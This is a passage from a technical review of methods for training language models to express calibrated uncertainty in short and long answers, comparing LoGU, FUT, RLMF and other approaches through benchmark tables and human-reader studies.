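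| Model and training | Long: unknown facts hedged | Long: known facts correct | Long: EA | Short: unknown facts hedged | Short: known facts correct | Short: EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 2.4 | 89.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama, short | 13.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| Llama, mixture | 34.2 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 38.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama, long | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 71.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 |
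| Mistral, prompt only | 2.2 | 78.9 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 89.7 | 53.8 |
| Mistral, short | 10.8 | 79.5 | 47.0 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral, mixture | 43.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 28.1 | 81.9 | 59.5 |
| Mistral, long | 37.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones, but training on short answers doesn't help with long ones, and the combined scores support this. Training on short answers raised the combined score for short answers by 8 to 10 points but did not change the score for long ones. Training on long answers raised the score for short answers by 7 to 9 points.

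The gains on long answers from long training are less impressive. Mistral's combined score rose by 5 points and Llama's by only 0.4. Llama hedged many more unknown facts, but it also stated far fewer of the facts it knew, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The generous definition of "known" makes this result look somewhat worse than it is. The definition also favors the short format, since it is based on the model's answers to the same short questions. Even before training, both models stated fewer of their known facts correctly in a paragraph than in short answers.

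For both models, the mixture had the best combined score on long questions and the worst of the three trained versions on short ones. The researchers describe the mixture as falling between the other two, which doesn't fit these results. They also varied the share of long examples from 10% to 90%. Over that range, Mistral's score on short questions fell by 7.8 points, while its score on long questions rose and then fell. They seem to have chosen the 70% share using results on UNCLE itself, which would slightly inflate the mixture's scores.

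#### Is length the cause?

The short and long training data differ in subject, labeling and how they express uncertainty, as well as in length. The short targets are refusals of a whole question, such as "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". A model can't easily use that sentence in a paragraph that must cover six facts when it knows four of them. The long targets hedge single facts, as in "I am not sure when she was born", which also works as an answer to a short question. In the short data, a question is labeled unknown if one of ten answers is wrong, while LoGU checks the claims in a single answer. A cleaner test of length would be to split LoGU's long answers into single claims, train one model on the claims and another on the whole answers, and compare the two.

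Answer length does affect how a model hedges, though, even without uncertainty training. Given ten examples of hedged answers, Llama without that training hedged 86% of unknown facts in short answers and stated only 23% of known facts correctly. In long answers, the same method led it to hedge 12.5% of unknown facts and state 76% of known facts correctly. A developer who tuned such a prompt on short-answer questions would badly misjudge its effect on long answers.

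The paper charts how often a model treats the same fact differently in the two formats, but the chart doesn't fit the main results. The chart shows the short-trained Llama hedging 40% of all facts in both formats, while the main results imply that this model hedged only about 11% of facts in long answers.

The researchers used UNCLE only for testing, but they report no check for entities that also appear in the training data. LoGU's data includes the thousands of subjects in WildHallu, and UNCLE includes Jackie Chan, Amazon and Pluto, so some overlap is likely. UNCLE's long answers are also only a paragraph long. It is not known whether hedges stay accurate over several pages, where an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer.

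### Faithfulness on ten tasks

The test on new subjects is different for methods that aim at faithfulness, because their hedges only have to match how consistently the model answers, even where the model is often wrong. Eikema and colleagues trained with FUT on six kinds of fact from PopQA, then tested on two other sets of short questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Faithfulness was 0.76 and 0.77, close to their best results on PopQA.

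Liu and colleagues found smaller gains when they retrained FUT on other models and tested it on ten sets of 1,000 examples each. The sets include PopQA, trivia, science exams, mathematics problems and a task in which the model judges whether another answer contains a hallucination. Average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 lost much of its accuracy. When given a carefully worded request to hedge, based on *MetaFaith*, the two models scored 0.67 and 0.63 without training.

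These scores use a revised version of cMFG, with the equally filled bands that Gani and colleagues also use. On the original measure, FUT raised Llama's average from 0.52 to 0.69, nearly three times the gain on the revised one, but Qwen's only from 0.53 to 0.58. One odd result inflates Qwen's gain on the revised measure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the untrained Qwen scored 0.07, which would mean its wording was off by almost the whole scale. Without that set, Qwen's average rose from about 0.59 to 0.67.

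Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that FUT works mainly on questions similar to its training task. The retrained Llama scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on all ten sets. Qwen scored only 0.57 on PopQA, the source of its training data, and did better on eight of the nine other sets. Poor transfer therefore can't fully explain these scores. The choice of model may matter more. In the original experiments, Tülu 3 8B, which shares its base model with Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.71 on PopQA, well below the two OLMo models.

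One published example also shows the retrained Llama misusing a hedge. Asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the model replied that it was "very likely" that it did not have enough information to tell. In FUT's training data, "very likely" marks a fairly confident answer, but here the model attached it to an admission of ignorance.

#### A reinforcement method with better scores

Liu and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), does much better. The model writes a number between 0 and 1 after each sentence, and the training rewards numbers that match the agreement among its samples. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then adds the verbal hedges, choosing from a list of phrases for each level of confidence.

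The table gives average faithfulness on the revised measure, then accuracy. The RLMF results refer to the numbers, before rewriting.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| Request to hedge (*MetaFaith*) | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| RLMF | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |
| RLMF without its first stage | about 0.81 / 39% | about 0.69 / 53% |

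The verbal hedges scored 0.82 and 0.83, so the rewriting barely reduces faithfulness. A constant hedge at 0.5 would score about 0.75 if agreement covered the whole range. Both scores are above that, and FUT's averages are below it.

However, RLMF had an advantage over FUT. Before the reinforcement stage, the model learned the output format through SFT on answers to 200 questions from each of the ten test tasks, with agreement scores as the confidence labels. It had therefore already seen suitable confidence levels for every kind of question in the test. Liu and colleagues describe RLMF as training on a single dataset, PopQA, but that applies only to the reinforcement stage.

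Without that first stage, Llama still does well, but Qwen drops to about 0.69, barely above FUT (last row of the table). So the evidence that RLMF carries over from PopQA to unfamiliar tasks is good for Llama and weak for Qwen. When each of three other datasets replaced PopQA in the reinforcement stage, average faithfulness stayed at 0.80 or 0.81, but Qwen's accuracy fell to between 41% and 47%.

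#### The same confidence on different subjects

Ideally, "70% sure" would mean the same thing whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama after a simpler form of reinforcement learning on PopQA suggest that it doesn't quite. They measured faithfulness separately for answers with different levels of agreement, on PopQA, on the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA, and on two sets of exam questions, SciQ and MMLU:

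| Agreement | PopQA | SimpleQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the lowest band, agreement is close to zero, so the gap must be almost entirely overconfidence. The gap averages 0.41 on MMLU's exam questions and 0.23 on SimpleQA's obscure facts. The model therefore stated a confidence of roughly 0.45 on MMLU and 0.3 on SimpleQA for answers that hardly any of its samples supported. In the highest band, where a gap can only be underconfidence, the model was again more confident on the exam questions. Its stated confidence apparently depends partly on the kind of question, as the difficulty explanation predicts. With a fixed table that turns numbers into phrases, the wording would have the same bias.

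### Larger models

Nearly all the models trained to hedge long answers are small. Summary distillation used a model with 7 billion parameters, and LoGU used models with 7 and 8 billion. FUT used models with 7 to 13 billion and RLMF used models with 1.7 to 8 billion, but both methods were tested mostly on short answers. HALT used models with up to 70 billion, but mainly trained them to omit claims. Two earlier experiments trained commercial models, GPT-3 and Gemini 1.0, on short answers.

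Model size made little difference to the scores within the small range that Liu and colleagues tested. Across Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, RLMF scored 0.82 to 0.83 and FUT scored 0.64 to 0.67. FUT reduced accuracy by 17 points in both the smallest and largest models, but did not reduce it in the middle one.

They also tested three commercial models without further training. They told each model in a system prompt to hedge when uncertain, and set its reasoning to the lowest level available.

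| Model | Faithfulness, revised measure | Faithfulness, original measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 69% |

After RLMF, Llama 3.1 8B is more faithful than all three models on both measures. Most people would still find Gemini 3.1 Pro more useful, since it answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama. The comparison shows that greater knowledge and a request to hedge are not enough to produce faithful hedges, though it doesn't show what the same training would do for a larger model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

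Larger models have an advantage on calibration error, because a model that is usually right can state every claim as certain and still have a modest error. In Band and colleagues' test, GPT-4's unhedged biographies were 71.8% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.282, nearly as low as the trained Llama 2 7B's 0.266. When they asked GPT-4 to add probabilities, the error fell to 0.210, but more than half of that improvement came from a rise in accuracy to 76.0% rather than from better hedging.

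On UNCLE, larger models hedged less in long answers than smaller ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 hedged 1.1% of the facts it didn't know, and the 70-billion-parameter version hedged 0.8%. The share fell from 4.0% to 2.8% for Qwen2 and from 2.2% to 1.9% for Mistral. GPT-4 had the highest share of the ten models, at 6.0%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and all had explicit instructions to express any uncertainty.

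## Studies with human readers

Most of the scores for hedged answers come from language models that stand in for readers. Three studies also recruited people, but asked them to do quite different things:

| Study | Readers | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | ten crowdworkers | say how likely a paragraph makes its main answer seem | what readers conclude from the text |
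| Yang and colleagues | three students | rate answers for helpfulness and fluency | what readers like |
| Liu and colleagues | three graduate students | choose between two sets of answers | what readers like |

People can like an answer that misleads them, so only the study by Band and colleagues bears on whether hedges help readers judge correctly.

### Reading confidence from a paragraph

The crowdworkers saw a TriviaQA question, its correct answer and a paragraph on the subject written by one of three versions of Llama 2 7B. They picked the answer that the paragraph presented as most likely, stated how much confidence the paragraph expressed in it, and marked whether that answer was correct. Their instructions were to ignore what they already knew and to take the text literally.

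Band and colleagues selected these readers from 117 applicants. Of these, 32 passed a short test, and the 15 who did best on a second, hour-long test went on to the main task. The researchers later dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with those of Claude 2, the simulated reader. The final data cover 1,008 questions with three paragraphs each. The table compares the results with those of the simulated reader on the full test set.

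| Version of Llama 2 7B | Human accuracy | Human ECE | Simulated accuracy | Simulated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged, trained for accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Summary distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

Hedging cut the human calibration error by more than two thirds, far more than chance could explain. The best hedged model and the unhedged one were almost equally accurate, with 606 and 601 correct answers. The benefit of the reinforcement stage is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the two hedged models overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145). For all three models, accuracy was about four points lower with human readers than in simulation, perhaps because the workers were stricter or this sample of questions was harder.

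The human and simulated averages are close, but the individual readings differ more. For the two hedged models, workers' reported confidence correlated with Claude 2's at only about 0.62. Pairs of workers agreed better, with correlations of 0.72 after summary distillation and 0.89 after reinforcement learning, though these come from only about 50 questions. Dropping the workers who disagreed most with Claude 2 made people and the model look more alike than they would in an unfiltered group.

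The instruction to read literally probably exaggerates the benefit of hedging. The unhedged model's calibration error of 0.404 equals its share of wrong answers, so the workers must have given its flat statements a confidence of almost 100%. Someone who has caught a chatbot in a few errors would believe such statements less, which would make the unhedged model's calibration error smaller. The workers also saw the correct answer before they judged the paragraph, and they made no decisions based on what they read. The study shows that people can extract the stated confidence from a paragraph, but not that they would act on it sensibly.

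It also provides little evidence about verbal hedges, because the models usually gave their confidence in the main answer as a percentage, and the examples in the instructions also used numbers.

### What a phrase means to different people

To score a verbal hedge, researchers have to convert it into a probability. For their automatic test on biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 ten phrases with typical values from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten of how people understand such words. FUT's scale also draws on research with human readers, yet the two differ for every one of these phrases:

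| Phrase | Agreement score for which FUT uses it | Value from Wallsten |
|---|---|---|
| almost impossible | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| unlikely | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| possible | 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.3 |
| likely | 0.55 to 0.7 | 0.75 |

If a FUT-trained model calls it "possible" that Edda Varnholt was born in 1948, about half of its samples should be consistent with that year. A reader who follows Wallsten's values would take "possible" to mean 30%. Faithfulness scores have the same problem, since two judges using different scales could score the same answer differently. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the instructions for the language model that judges hedges include an "almost impossible" sentence with a score of 0.2, four times Wallsten's value.

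Liu and colleagues built a larger table for their own hedges from two surveys, by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider (2023) and Tao and colleagues (2025). They averaged the human ratings of each phrase and sorted the phrases into bands 0.05 wide. For each sentence, the rewriting model receives 20 randomly chosen phrases from the band that matches the sentence's confidence score. Their charts show that people rate the same phrase differently, but the table includes only the average.

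Averaging readers' interpretations of a hedge can hide serious disagreement. Suppose half of all readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 90%. If claims with this hedge are true 75% of the time, the hedge is perfectly calibrated for the average reader, but off by 15 percentage points for every individual reader. In the earlier example, doctors should commit to a diagnosis only above 70% confidence. The half who read "likely" as 60% would therefore leave the question open and lose 0.3 points, although they would lose only 0.25 on average by committing.

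#### Phrases as distributions

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the disagreement by representing each phrase as a distribution of readings. They use the Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean $\mu$ is the average reading of the phrase, and its concentration $\kappa$ rises as readers agree more:

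$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \kappa=\alpha+\beta,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Two phrases with a mean of 0.75 can therefore differ greatly in how much their readings vary. The standard deviation is 0.19 with a concentration of 4 and 0.09 with a concentration of 20.

However, the readings come from language models. One model writes unverifiable statements using each phrase, and a group of other models rates how confident each statement sounds, three times per model. The concentration therefore measures how much these models agree with one another and with their own repeated ratings. Models with similar training may agree more than people do, and the correlation of 0.62 between Claude 2 and the crowdworkers is a reason not to treat models and people as interchangeable.

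The phrases serve as a dictionary for correcting a model's finished answers without training the model. The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, as a distribution, and adjusts the mean with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. It then looks up phrases with a similar distribution, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Across five open models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%. The method aims to keep the distribution as concentrated as it was for the original wording, so an ambiguous answer should get an equally ambiguous hedge. A phrase that everyone understands the same way would presumably serve most readers better.

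Yeh and colleagues also report gains of up to 66% in what they call faithfulness, which has nothing to do with agreement between samples. Their measure starts from the distribution of readings $S$ and adds the truth as one more observation, raising $\alpha$ by 1 if the answer is right and $\beta$ by 1 if it is wrong. With $S^*$ for the updated distribution, the score is

$$\text{FD}=\kappa\cdot\text{KL}(S^*\,\|\,S)$$

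and lower is better. The idea is that a wrong answer does more harm if everyone reads it as confident. For a wrong answer and a mean of 0.75, the formula gives 1.21 at a concentration of 4 and 1.44 at 20.

But the measure also favors ambiguous phrases when the hedge is appropriate. If claims with this hedge are true 75% of the time, the average score is 0.42 for the phrase that readers disagree about and 0.48 for the one they agree on. The score approaches zero as the concentration does. A developer who chose phrases by this measure alone would end up with hedges that each reader interprets differently.

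### Ratings of helpfulness and fluency

The readers in the LoGU study had bachelor's degrees in computer science and no connection with the project. They rated Mistral-7B's answers to 100 requests from Bios, WildHallu and LongFact on scales from 1 to 5. For each request, they rated four answers: one from the original model, one from the original model when prompted to express uncertainty, and two from versions with the full LoGU training. One of these versions was trained on answers with a target of 20% hedged claims, and the other on answers with a target of 60%. The readers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

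Readers found the answers from the 20% version the most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the original ones. Both ratings dropped noticeably for the 60% version. Yang and colleagues show the ratings in a chart and don't give the averages in the text, but they report that the ratings also varied least for the 20% version. The 20% is the share of claims hedged in the training answers. The trained model hedges a similar share in its own answers, 17 to 25% depending on the question set.

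The helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because readers didn't have to work out which claims to believe. Highlighting marked every claim as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The instructions also reserved the top score for answers with a high proportion of correct information and few or no errors, and told readers that admitting uncertainty is generally better than being wrong on an important point. Under these instructions, an answer with fewer false assertions should almost automatically get a higher rating. Without the highlighting, readers might well prefer the original answer, because an invented birth date looks as helpful as a real one.

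The drop at 60% is more informative. When the researchers trained Mistral with SFT alone, the support rates at 20% and 60% were within two points on all three question sets. If the same holds after the full training, the readers were mainly reacting to the number of hedges rather than to additional errors. A few of the readers' comments also favor hedging over omission, because an appropriate hedge can point out an essential fact that the model doesn't know, such as the date of birth in a biography.

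Yang and colleagues argue against percentages because readers may struggle to tell 60% from 80% and may tire of numbers in a long text. Their study can't show whether this is true, since none of the four answers used percentages. The crowdworkers who read the paragraphs by Band and colleagues seem to have understood percentages well enough, but they had passed two tests of this skill and had to follow only one answer per paragraph.

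### Natural wording against fixed phrases

Liu and colleagues compared their method with FUT on 60 questions, with answers from both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for 120 comparisons in total. The questions covered general knowledge, science, and matters that nobody can answer with certainty. Each set of questions came with an imaginary user: an undergraduate revising for an exam, a doctoral student checking facts for a publication, or a consultant advising clients on sensitive topics. The readers saw three answers from each method, in random order, and chose the better set on four criteria. Counting ties as half a win, the context-adapted hedges won by wide margins:

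| Criterion | Share of comparisons won against FUT |
|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 98% |
| Naturalness | 98% |
| Helpfulness | 95% |
| Suitability for the user | 96% |

Agreement between the readers was very high, at 0.93 on a similar scale to the kappa above (Krippendorff's alpha).

The published examples help explain the result. Nearly all of FUT's answers begin with similar phrases, such as "It is quite likely that" or "It is somewhat doubtful that". In response to a question about forest soils, one says it is "somewhat doubtful that sandy soil is the correct answer". The other method's answers sound more like ordinary speech. One gives Magnolia Pictures as a "best guess" for the producer of the film *Compliance*, with a warning that this could easily be wrong. The researchers noticed the repeated phrases and sentence structures when they inspected the answers themselves, and found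 them especially common in longer texts. They don't report specific complaints from the readers, but the ratings for variety suggest that the readers noticed the repetition too.

Much of the advantage may come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rewrote the answers from Liu and colleagues' method, with 20 phrases to choose from and a description of the user. FUT's answers came directly from an 8-billion-parameter model. Having Gemini rewrite FUT's answers in the same way would show how much the underlying training contributes.

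The readers also saw neither the correct answers nor the agreement scores, so they couldn't use them to check whether a hedge was appropriate. They could have preferred a well-written hedge on a fact that the model reliably gets right. The evidence that this method's hedges are more faithful than FUT's comes from the automatic tests.

The readers liked variety, but it could make hedges harder to interpret. FUT has nine phrases, so someone who uses such a model every day could gradually learn how often the claims it calls "likely" are true, even if they first understood the word differently. The rewriting model uses many more phrases, so a user would see each one too rarely to learn what it means. To test this, researchers would have to show people both kinds of answer over several weeks and ask how likely they think each claim is before revealing whether it is true.
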